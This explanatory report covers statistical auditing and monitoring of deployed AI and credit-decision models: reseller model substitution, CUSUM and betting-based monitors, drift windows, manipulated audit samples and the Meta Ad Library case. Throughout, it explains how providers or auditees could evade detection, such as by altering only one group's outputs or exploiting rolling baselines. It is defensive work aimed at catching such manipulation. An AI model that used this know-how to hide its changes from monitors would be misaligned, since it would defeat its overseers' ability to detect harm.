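*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) reported an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, a fingerprinting method that matches responses to known models identified a different model from the one advertised.

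At all three resellers, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check, and it also passed the MMD test when the prompts were competition mathematics problems. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its accuracy through the resellers was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's official API. On a set of legal questions, its accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower than through the official API. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the real model but reduced or turned off its reasoning to save money.

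The MMD test's results also depended on the prompts. It flagged Gemini 2.5 Flash at two of the three resellers on PhD-level science questions, and at all three on two sets of harmful requests. In a controlled trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest services and missed 18.7% of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify that the service is faithful.

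### A change confined to one group's prompts

Suppose the lender uses a hosted language model to assess applications, and the provider changes the model's answers only for applicants in group B. If the test prompts are Wikipedia passages or mathematics problems, none of them involves an applicant from that group, so the test may miss the change.

Detection depends on how the provider makes the change. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code and could detect the difference on Wikipedia passages, because the training had also affected responses unrelated to code. Retraining a model to treat B differently might leave similar traces. But a provider could instead send B's applications to another model, or add hidden instructions only to those prompts, and every other response would stay the same.

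Including a few prompts about B in a general test doesn't help much. The MMD statistic is an average over prompts, so if one prompt in 25 is about B, the signal is a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the change affected every prompt. API-TAIL allowed between five and eight unusual responses in 200 before raising an alarm. If 2% of those 200 prompts were about B, only four responses would be altered, too few to trigger an alarm by themselves.

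The rank test can also miss changes because it pools the ranks from all prompts. Suppose 80% of the prompts concern A and 20% concern B. If A's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and B's between 0.8 and 1, the pooled ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test detects no difference, although the responses for both groups have changed. A provider might find this hard to arrange exactly, but the same kind of cancellation keeps the lender's approval rate at 50%.

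Some tests would be unsuitable even if every prompt were one of B's applications. If the honest model approves half of them and the altered one approves 30%, each extra rejection is an answer the honest model could easily have given. API-TAIL looks for individual responses that are unlikely to come from the honest model, so it could miss the change entirely.

The lender should therefore use real applications as prompts, analyse each group separately and compare decisions as well as wording. The 47 cases calculated earlier for a single subgroup test would usually be enough to detect a cut as deep as B's. Borderline applications would be especially useful, for the same reason that Chauvin and colleagues choose prompts with tied answers.

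## How should monitoring run over time?

Each test described so far compares two sets of decisions once. A lender monitoring its model repeats the test every week while the model is in use, and the false alarms add up. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate, running it weekly gives an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps recalculating a p-value and stops as soon as it is significant is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

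The lender could make each weekly test stricter. Group B supplies about 500 decisions a week, so its weekly approval rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the rate falls from 50% to 45%, one week gives a z-score of about 2.2. A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, but it raises the threshold to 3.3. Each weekly test then has only a 14% chance of detecting the fall, so the lender would wait seven weeks on average to detect it.

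Slow changes are even harder to detect. If someone cuts B's approval rate by half a percentage point a week, it drops from 50% to 30% in 40 weeks. But the week-to-week difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so a lender that compares each week only with the last would almost never notice the decline. The lender needs a method that accumulates evidence from week to week.

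### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a quality-control method from the 1950s. To watch for a fall in B's approval rate, the lender starts a running total S at zero and updates it each week:

1. Calculate the week's z-score, z = (this week's rate − baseline rate) ÷ standard deviation.
2. Update the total: new S = max(0, old S − z − k). The constant k is called the allowance.
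3. Raise an alarm if S exceeds a limit h.

When nothing has changed, z averages zero and the allowance pulls the total back down. Because the total can't go below zero, a run of good weeks for B can't leave a negative total that would offset later harm. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, is used to detect rises.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a fall from 50% to 45% adds about 1.7 to the total each week. The total would reach 5.2 after three weeks and set off the alarm. With random variation, the average wait is about three and a half weeks.

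Engineers choose the allowance and limit by their effect on the average run length. The statistical software company SAS defines this as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect. The usual allowance of 0.5 standard deviations therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, which is 2.2 points for B.

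With these settings, the chart that tracks falls in B's rate gives a false alarm about once every 930 weeks, or 18 years. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) lists 4 as a common limit. A limit of 4 would detect the 5-point fall about half a week sooner, but would give a false alarm every six and a half years.

The next table compares the chart with a single weekly test that has the same false-alarm rate.

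| Fall in B's approval rate | Average wait with a weekly test | Average wait with the chart | Approvals lost before the chart's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 230 weeks | 48 weeks | 240 |
| 2 points | 68 weeks | 12 weeks | 120 |
| 3 points | 24 weeks | 7 weeks | 100 |
| 5 points | 5 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 90 |
| 10 points | 1.1 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 95 |

The weekly test is faster than the chart only for large cuts. With the chart, B loses around 100 approvals before the alarm whatever the size of the cut, unless the cut is very small. The chart would detect the gradual cut of half a point a week in about the ninth week, when B's rate had fallen to 45.5% and B had lost about 110 approvals.

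None of this helps if the lender charts only its overall approval rate. A 5-point fall in group B's rate would lower the overall rate by 1 point, which a chart would take about ten weeks to detect. If group A's rate rises by 1.25 points to compensate, the overall chart stays flat. But the chart for rises in A's rate would raise an alarm after about nine weeks.

### Running charts for real groups

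A lender with one chart for each of 1,000 groups would get about one false alarm a week, so it has to raise the alarm limits, just as it would when running many subgroup tests in a single month. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) combines the charts by tracking the highest subgroup total. This method can be more powerful than one chart for everyone when performance declines in only one of the listed groups, but it needs more initial data to estimate a baseline for each group.

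An error in that baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. If the lender estimates B's rate from eight weeks of decisions, the standard error is 0.8 points. If the estimate is too high by that amount, ordinary weeks look slightly low on the chart, and false alarms come about every 76 weeks instead of every 930. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) handles an unknown baseline by re-estimating it from past data as monitoring continues and adjusting the alarm limit to match.

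The mix of applicants within a group can also change. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for medical imaging, predicts how likely the AI is to report a finding, given details such as the patient's age and sex. Its charts then add up the differences between the AI's outputs and these predictions. The study fitted the prediction models only to cases from the baseline period. A lender that copied the method would need to do the same, because if a model were refitted to recent decisions, its predictions would reflect the manipulation.

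Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, tested a CUSUM chart on 200 simulated batches of 1,000 mammograms. They tracked the model's sensitivity (recall). After batch 100, they added 30 percentage points to the share of images from a group on which the model did worse.

| Group whose share increased | False alarms | Detection delay |
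|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients | 1 | 1 batch |
| Patients aged 80 and over | 4 | 2 batches |

These delays are short, but the researchers chose the allowance after trying eleven values, which may make the results look better than they otherwise would. The data also contained only 67 positive images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, so the simulation had to reuse them many times.

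The chart tracked sensitivity for the whole batch, so better detection for everyone else could have hidden the subgroup's decline. A hospital worried about manipulation would need a separate chart for each subgroup.

### Tests by betting

A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one. An outside auditor who might accuse a lender of discrimination needs a stronger guarantee, that the chance of ever making a false accusation is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks at the data. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, provide one by treating the audit as a gambling game:

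1. The auditor starts with imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing each pair of decisions, one from group A and one from group B, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½, using only earlier decisions.
3. The auditor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × (a − b), where a and b are 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection.
4. If the wealth reaches 1 ÷ α, the auditor stops and reports a difference. For a 5% error rate, α is 0.05 and the target is 20.

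If the lender approves both groups at the same rate, the multiplier averages 1 for any stake, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Wealth that starts at 1 then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). This limit applies to the entire game, so the auditor can check after every decision and stop at any time.

In the lender example, 55% of A and 30% of B get approved. With a stake of ½, the auditor's wealth grows by half when the applicant from A is approved and the one from B is rejected, which happens in 38.5% of pairs. It halves in the 13.5% of pairs where the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

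0.385 × ln 1.5 + 0.135 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0625

so the auditor reaches 20 after about ln 20 ÷ 0.0625, or 48 pairs. That is less than a day's applications from B. For a 5-point cut in B with a matching rise in A, the best stake is smaller and the auditor needs about 770 pairs, or a week and a half of B's applications.

Both figures assume a good stake from the start. In practice, an algorithm learns the stake from earlier pairs, so the audit takes longer. Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ gap², so halving the gap makes the audit about four times as long. To tolerate a gap of up to ε, the auditor subtracts ε from the difference in each bet and splits the starting wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap.

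The researchers compared betting with repeated permutation tests on data about credit default, income and health insurance. Without a correction, the repeated tests raised false alarms far more often than their nominal rate. Halving the significance level at each repeat made false alarms less frequent, but the tests then took longer than betting to detect unfairness. Betting was also faster than the corrected tests when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

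Other sequential methods can also save queries, though some lack this guarantee. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions exceeded 5 percentage points. The test used around 200 queries on average for gaps of about 17 points and around 2,400 for gaps of about 9 points, compared with 4,000 for a test of fixed size. But with the smaller gaps, 25% to 30% of the sequential audits ended without a conclusion, while the fixed test was right at least 95% of the time.

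Betting also lets an auditor switch to another subgroup after each result. In the method by Zhou and colleagues, the auditor bets that the chosen subgroup performs below a minimum standard. Some audits reached a conclusion after 20 observations, so the method suits cases where an expert has to judge each output by hand. As with other subgroup searches, finding no failing subgroup proves little unless the search would have found one if it existed.

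### Changes that begin late

A lender's model may treat everyone fairly for two years before someone alters it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes how to adapt betting tests to detect such a change. The monitor starts a new betting game every week, adds up the wealth from all the games, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Games that started just before the change include little data from the earlier period. *E-detectors* (2022) developed this approach, which needs few assumptions about how the data are distributed.

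The guarantee becomes weaker because some false alarms are now certain in the long run. With a threshold of 20, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks. To guarantee the chart's 930 weeks, the lender would need a threshold of 930. A single game takes about 2.3 times as long to reach 930 as to reach 20 (ln 930 ÷ ln 20).

The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) ran such detectors on the output of real forecasting systems, and they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often the installed monitor raises alarms on clean data. Seasonal patterns in loan applications could also set off alarms, so a lender should replay a trusted year of decisions through the monitor before relying on it.

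Legitimate changes in the overall approval rate also trigger alarms. If the lender becomes more cautious and approves 45% of both groups, B's chart will alarm even though B is treated the same as A. One solution is to take each week's total approvals as given and test only how they are split between the groups. With 1,250 approvals among 2,500 applicants, B should get about 250, with a standard deviation of 10. Moving 25 of B's approvals to A gives a z-score of 2.5, slightly higher than the 2.2 from testing B's rate alone.

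Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applies this idea to models that predict which mortgages will be paid off early. Early repayments jump when interest rates fall, so Xu tests which loans are repaid early, given the month's total. Each month, the method starts a new series of confidence intervals for the strength of the link between the model's scores and early repayment. It raises an alarm when the intervals from different starting months have no value in common. If the link never changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

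On US mortgage data from January 2016 onwards, the method signalled a weaker link in April 2018 for a model left unchanged since 2015, and a stronger link in August 2019 for a model retrained every January. In an earlier period, an alarm coincided with the first January retraining.

### Which periods should the monitor compare?

Many monitors compare a recent window of data with a reference window. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) gives a criterion for whether such a scheme can miss drift. A scheme cannot detect every drift if a quantity, such as group B's approval rate, can change over time and still have the same average in every window the scheme compares, and common schemes allow this.

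The criterion assumes unlimited data and a distance measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical. A scheme that meets it can still miss a small change in a real sample, but one that fails it cannot detect some changes, however much data it collects.

A lender can use the criterion to find which changes its monitoring scheme would miss. Suppose it compares every week with the average of the same eight reference weeks. A change can go undetected only if each later week's average still equals the reference average. The scheme can therefore miss only changes within the eight reference weeks or within a single week.

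Tests for change within a block cover both. The lender can split a block at every possible point, compare the approval rates before and after each split, and use a permutation test to check whether the largest difference could be due to chance. Hinder and colleagues report that such detectors avoid the gap in window coverage. These tests have lower power, however, because each part of the block is small. If the lender splits a week's 500 decisions from B in half, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 4.5 points, so only swings of about 13 points or more would stand out clearly.

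Another remedy is to compare results with several reference periods, because a change then goes unnoticed only if it shows up in none of the comparisons. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, compares each run with the previous 7 days to catch sudden drops, and the 7-day average with a 30-day average to catch slow decline. It also raises an alert when quality suddenly improves, because that usually means a fault in the data. A lender could use a similar alert for unexplained gains in group A. Each added comparison produces its own false alarms, and longer windows need more time to collect data. The 30-day check in MOSS starts working about a week after deployment.

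A reference period can also contain the problem from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied long conversations with language models. Performance began to decline in the first exchange, before the monitor had collected any reference data, so the monitor treated the decline as normal. CUSUM rules developed on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations in a second model and 1 of 18 in a third. A lender can reduce this risk by using independently checked decisions as its reference.

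### Rolling and frozen baselines

Many monitors update their reference automatically to avoid repeated alarms about legitimate changes. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) reviewed detectors that set the length of their reference window from the data. They warned that detectors at the time could not distinguish natural drift from injected drift, so a system might adapt to false data. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that slow changes during the calibration period weakened every detector tested. Khilar recommended keeping frozen baselines alongside rolling ones and checking whether alarm thresholds have drifted.

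The lender can calculate how much a rolling baseline would absorb. If B's approval rate falls by r points a week and the baseline is the average of the previous w weeks, the gap between the current week and the baseline settles at

r × (w + 1) ÷ 2

With an eight-week baseline, the gap is 4.5 × r. The chart's allowance for B is 1.1 points, so it would hardly respond to a decline slower than a quarter of a point a week, which could add up to nearly 13 points in a year. A 26-week baseline lowers that limit to about 4 points a year but takes longer to adjust to legitimate changes. With a frozen baseline, the chart would detect a decline of a quarter of a point a week after about 14 weeks, when B's rate would have fallen by 3.5 points.

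Frozen baselines also require substantially less computation, according to *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tested both kinds on e-commerce data. Their main drawback is that they become outdated. If a new product legitimately lowers B's approval rate by 2 points, a frozen chart will alarm after about 12 weeks and keep alarming until someone resets it.

The reset is then the weak point, because whoever approves it decides what counts as normal. Someone outside the team that runs the model should approve each reset and record the reason. The lender should also keep the old baselines, since small resets can add up just as small model updates can.

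Sometimes the old baseline is no longer usable. *What Changed?* (2026) proposes a monitor with a third result besides the two usual kinds of drift. If recent inputs barely overlap with the reference data, the monitor reports that the two periods are not comparable, and the operator has to collect more data or reset the reference. This might happen to a lender that enters a new market. Until it had a new baseline, the lender could still compare how it treated groups A and B within the same week.

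## Can an auditor trust a data sample chosen by the organisation under audit?

So far the lender has monitored its own model and has had every reason to use accurate records. An outside auditor usually depends on data from the organisation under audit. In the audits that Lafargue and colleagues study, the auditor computes the disparate impact ratio from a sample that the organisation submits, and a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the full records. A dishonest organisation therefore wants a sample that meets the 0.8 threshold and still looks like a random draw from those records.

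An authority with the full records can calculate the true ratio, so it doesn't need the sample to learn whether the lender treats both groups alike. Comparing the sample with the records shows whether the lender misled the auditor, which is a separate offence in this scheme. But the authority steps in only for a regulatory review or a court case, so most audits rely on the sample.

### How large does the sample have to be?

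After the manipulation, the lender approves 55% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.55. If A's rate in the sample is also 55%, B's has to be 44% for the ratio to reach 0.8. The authority can test whether a random draw from the full records would plausibly give 44% for B when the actual rate is 30%.

With 40 records from B, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or 7.2 percentage points. The z-score is 14 ÷ 7.2, or about 1.9, just under the limit of 1.96, so the sample passes a 5% test. With 200 records from B, the standard error is 3.2 points and the z-score is about 4.3, so the sample fails. If the sample has the same mix as the applications, it contains 200 records in total in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

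The ratio also depends on A's rate, so the authority would do better to test both rates together. It can calculate B's rate minus 0.8 times A's rate, which is −14 percentage points in the full records and at least zero in any sample that meets the threshold. With about 50 records from B and 200 from A, every sample that meets the threshold fails a test at the 5% significance level.

That test would also flag one honest sample in 20, which is a lot if a flag leads to an accusation of fraud. Raising the limit to three standard errors nearly eliminates false accusations, but the authority then needs about 115 records from B and 460 from A, still less than 6% of one month's applications.

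### What did the representativeness tests detect?

Lafargue and colleagues measured how far a dishonest auditee could raise the ratio on seven data sets, with samples of 10% and 20% of the records. One data set had 5,000 records and the others 20,000 each. The authority used seven tests. Six of them apply three distance measures, each to the whole records and then to group and decision only. Two of the measures, the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy, appeared among the distributional checks. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is a category's share of the full records and q is its share of the sample, then

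KL divergence = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p)

The seventh test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on decisions. For each distance measure, the authority draws many random samples from the full records, each the same size as the submitted one. It raises an alarm if the submitted sample is further from the full records than 95% of the random samples are.

The table gives the highest ratio that any sample reached without failing a test.

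| What the model predicts | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult data set) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No increase |
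| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In four of the seven data sets, no undetected sample had a ratio near 0.8. In two of the other three, the true ratio was already close to the threshold, so a small change was enough. In the third, the bank fraud data, the true ratio was only 0.35, but the model gives a positive prediction for only about 1% of cases. A sample of 2,000 records contains about 20 of them, so the ratio can change widely without much change in the sample as a whole. An authority should therefore set a minimum number of favourable decisions for each group, as well as a minimum number of records.

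The larger sample lowered the highest undetected ratio in every data set, and the effect was greater for images. In tests on a model that rates the attractiveness of celebrities in photographs, the true ratio was about 0.35. With 10% samples, the highest undetected ratio was at least 0.95 in 14 of 18 combinations of methods. With 20% samples, it was below 0.7 in all 18. The authority should set the sample size, because a smaller verified sample widens the auditor's tolerance. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes this weakness in its simulations.

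Using several tests also helped, because samples that pass one kind often fail another. On the Adult data, Lafargue and colleagues generated 10,000 samples with an older technique that keeps applicants' features close to the original distribution, and only five passed all seven tests. On three of the data sets, the tests based on KL divergence rejected every sample that contained altered records, because the KL divergence is infinite if a sample contains any kind of record that is missing from the full data. An authority can get the same protection more simply by looking up each submitted application in the full records and checking that the group and decision match.

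But seven tests, each run at the 5% level, could together flag up to 35% of honest samples. The authority can correct for this by running all seven on random samples from the full records and adjusting the limits until only 5% of the samples fail at least one test. The slowest test took about half a minute on 4,000 records, so computing time is not an obstacle.

The highest undetected ratios are for an auditee that knows which tests the authority will use. Lafargue and colleagues consider this assumption realistic, because the law might require the authority to disclose the tests. The auditee also has the full records, so it can run the tests before submitting a sample. An auditee that had to guess the tests would probably do worse, but an authority can't count on keeping them secret for long.

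Based on these results, they advise auditors not to let the audited organisation choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full records or request more samples. They also recommend combining tests that measure different properties and, above all, requiring large samples.

### Letting chance choose the records

An auditor who can see a numbered list of all applications can pick the sample with a random number generator. Some organisations can't or won't reveal that much, and an outsider would still have to trust whoever made the draw. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a protocol for this case. For the lender, it would work as follows:

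1. The lender computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every record. It mixes in a secret random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and sends the signed list of fingerprints to several independent servers.
2. A public network that issues a new random value every few seconds then publishes one that nobody could have known when the list arrived.
3. A fixed formula uses this value to select records from the list.
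4. The lender discloses the selected records, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. A missing record counts as a failure.

The draw is unbiased as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and nobody controls the random network. Preparing a list of 100,000 records takes about a fifth of a second.

A lender could still register several versions of its list and publish only the most favourable draw. Karamuk and colleagues consider a list of 1,000 records, ten of them bad, when the auditor sees a tenth of the list. A single draw has a 35% chance of containing no bad records. If the lender can secretly make five draws, the chance that at least one contains none rises to 88%. Their protocol therefore allows only one list under a name agreed in advance and counts an abandoned draw as a failed audit. As a result, a genuine server fault can also cause the lender to fail.

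Random selection makes widespread falsification very hard to hide. Suppose the lender changes 280 of B's rejections to approvals in its records, which raises B's apparent rate to 44%. If the auditor draws 100 of the 10,000 records at random and asks those applicants what the lender decided, the chance of finding at least one false record is 94%. If only one record were false, the same audit would have a 1% chance of finding it.

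The protocol can't reveal records that the lender left off the list. To raise B's rate to 44% by omission, the lender would have to leave out about 636 of B's 1,400 rejections. That would shrink the list from 10,000 applications to 9,364 and B's share from 20% to 14.6%. An independent count of applications would expose the gap. The auditor could also find rejected applicants from B without the lender's help and ask the lender to show where each one is on the list. If 636 are missing, there is only about a 5% chance that five of B's rejected applicants chosen at random would all be on it.

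### Comparing the records with a second source

Asking applicants directly matters because an auditor can't use a representativeness test or a random draw to check whether the underlying records are true. The same problem arises when an auditor sends test cases to an interface the auditee has set up for audits, since the answers may differ from those real users get. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with no other source cannot detect altered answers that meet the fairness threshold. They propose comparing the answers with a second source that the auditee doesn't control, such as decisions collected from its public website.

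The two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the auditee is honest. People misremember dates and amounts, and a website may not show an applicant's group. The auditor first estimates how often the two sources would agree if the auditee were honest. If this share is p, the expected rate of mismatches is q = 1 − p. If the auditee has altered a share γ of its answers, the rate becomes

mismatch rate = γp + (1 − γ)q

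The first term covers altered answers that the second source exposes, and the second term covers honest answers that seem wrong because of noise. The auditor counts the mismatches and raises an alarm if the count is above a threshold that an honest auditee would stay at or below 95% of the time.

Suppose the lender has changed the 280 rejections, and the auditor surveys 200 applicants from group B, of whom 5% would misreport the decision. With an honest lender, about 10 answers would differ from the lender's records, and rarely more than 15. The altered records make up 14% of B's total, so the mismatch rate rises to 17.6%, or about 35 answers, and detection is almost certain. If the auditor instead surveys 200 applicants from both groups, only 2.8% of their records are false. The survey would then produce about 15 mismatches, and the auditor would have slightly less than an even chance of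 detecting the change.

The auditor can also check the direction of the mismatches. Faulty memories should produce some errors in both directions, but here the records would show far more approvals than the applicants report.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on census data, with a model that predicts high incomes for women at 0.24 times the rate for men. The simulated auditee altered its answers until the ratio appeared to be above 0.8. The second source did not record gender, so the auditor inferred it from first names, which was correct 94.2% of the time. With a budget of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the alteration using 127 cross-checks.

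About 340 cross-checks, a little under half of the query budget, made detection practically certain but left fewer queries for measuring fairness. The margin of error on the fairness ratio was about 0.57, so the auditor would know that the answers were false but not how unfair the real system was. Giving false answers and running an unfair system can lead to different legal penalties, and an auditor who wants to prove both needs a larger budget.

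The chance of detection also depends on which answers the auditee alters, and it ranged from 37% to 80% across four kinds of alteration. It was higher on the COMPAS criminal records, where the simulated system was so unfair that the auditee had to alter a large share of its answers.

The auditor must not take the expected mismatch rate from the auditee. If the lender persuades the auditor that 18% of applicants misreport their decisions, 35 mismatches out of 200 look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditee that can influence the expected rate in this way can always remove the test's power, and they recommend estimating the rate from outside sources such as a census. The data from the second source must also be genuine, so the auditor should collect it without revealing who is asking.

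### When the official data are incomplete

Comparing individual records with the second source finds false entries, but if the lender leaves some records out and submits only true ones, every submitted record will match. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the second source and look for each case in the official data.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, did this for two social media companies. EU law requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to public data, which TikTok and Meta provide through research interfaces. Bekavac and Mayer set up a test account on TikTok during the 2025 German election and another on Meta's Instagram during the 2024 US election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, then searched for the same posts through the research interfaces. Up to about half of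 the content and up to about 83% of the accompanying information were missing.

These gaps are far too large to be noise, but they don't prove an intent to deceive. Bekavac and Mayer attribute them to the platforms' restrictions, such as narrow definitions of public data, which both companies have since revised. Matching was also harder for Meta, because its research interface and Instagram use different identifiers. Whatever the reason, someone who relied on the research data would get a biased picture of what users see.

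Two data sources can also differ because they come from different products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, found that companies' consumer apps displayed different web sources from their programming interfaces. An auditor who sees a mismatch should therefore rule out ordinary design differences before alleging manipulation.

### Meta's Ad Library

An organisation under audit can also influence a sample that the auditor chooses, if it can predict the choice. In December 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported a case for Reuters (available on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*) involving Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

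In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's ad library for fraudulent advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Internal documents that Reuters reviewed show that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scams. The staff ran these searches repeatedly and deleted apparently fraudulent advertisements from both the library and the platforms. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, the staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none in the last four days.

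A prominent Japanese legislator publicly noted the decline, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. According to the documents, Meta then used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Carrier Management (2025), which republished the story, quotes a document describing a list of keywords for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

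Meta rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about removing scams from the library, because this also removes them from the platforms. He said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

Stone is right that the deletions removed real scams, and the search results were accurate in that the deleted advertisements were no longer running. But a clean result for the regulators' usual keywords is evidence about the whole platform only if advertisements under other keywords are equally free of scams, and Meta had concentrated on the keywords it expected regulators to use. The fall in user reports is better evidence of a general improvement, but Meta collects and publishes that figure itself.

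Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite the case as an example of how easily an auditee can manipulate a transparency tool when it can see the auditor's queries. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests similarly relied on the tests being predictable.

A regulator could have tested Meta's explanation by comparing the keywords it usually searched with new ones of the same kind. Suppose it found no scams among 200 advertisements under the usual keywords and 10 among 200 under the new ones. If scams were equally common under both sets, a gap that large would occur only about twice in 1,000 comparisons. However, each new keyword may work only once, because Meta could learn from the search what to clean up next.

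## Can a limited audit vouch for the model that is deployed?

An auditor who draws a random sample and checks it against a second source learns how the lender's model treated those applicants. The lender could then deploy a different model that gives the same answers for everyone in the sample, and the auditor could repeat every query without detecting the change.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines a stronger kind of audit for estimating a model's demographic parity gap. An audit is manipulation-proof within a margin ε if its estimate is within ε of the true gap for the audited model and for every other model that would have given the same outputs on the auditor's queries. The other models must belong to a class that the auditor knows the company uses, such as linear models.

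An audit's estimate can be accurate without being manipulation-proof. In a version of the paper's example, an auditor queries a random 100 of a group's 200 members. The estimated approval rate will almost certainly be within 10 percentage points of the true rate. But if the company's model can give any answers for the other 100, the company can later approve all or none of them without changing the audited answers, so the group's rate could end up anywhere in a 50-point range.

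Knowing the type of model can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender ranks its 10,000 applicants by a single published score and approves everyone above a cut-off. The auditor can query the applicant in the middle of the ranking, then the one in the middle of the half that contains the cut-off, and so on. After 14 queries, the auditor knows where the cut-off falls and therefore all 10,000 decisions. Yan and Zhang found the best possible query strategy for the general case, but it takes too long to compute. They also designed a more practical strategy that needs nearly as few queries.

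### What if the model can fit any answers?

This advantage disappears when the model is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered models that can produce any pattern of decisions. If the gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. They proved that after an audit,

width of the range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of A queried + share of B queried)

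The formula depends only on the number of queries in each group, so it makes no difference which members the auditor chooses, and no strategy can beat random sampling with the same number from each group. When every pattern of decisions is possible, an answer about one applicant gives no information about any other. If the lender's auditor queries 10% of each group, the width falls only from 2 to 1.8.

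Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated in August 2026 how much a company with such a model can always widen the gap after an audit:

increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

Here B is the number of queries (not group B), and N is the number of decisions the company would reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, which are the rejections in the group it favours and the approvals in the other group. Each query prevents at most one of these reversals, because the company can't change an answer the auditor has already seen.

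Suppose there are two groups of 5,000 and the company approves half of each. N is then 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. After 1,000 queries, the company can still reverse 4,000 of these decisions and create a gap of 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.8. The gap is that small only if the auditor spends every query on a decision the company wants to reverse. If the queries must also give an exact estimate of the gap, with half of them in each group, the possible gap is 0.9 by another of Verma and colleagues' formulas.

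The lender in the example needs to reverse only 400 of group B's 1,000 approvals. A random audit of 1,000 applications would cover about 100 of B's approvals, leaving about 900 that the lender could reverse.

Both results also assume a fixed list of applicants. Most of next month's applicants will be new, so an audit of this month's decisions would not limit how a fully flexible model treats them.

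### How flexible are real models?

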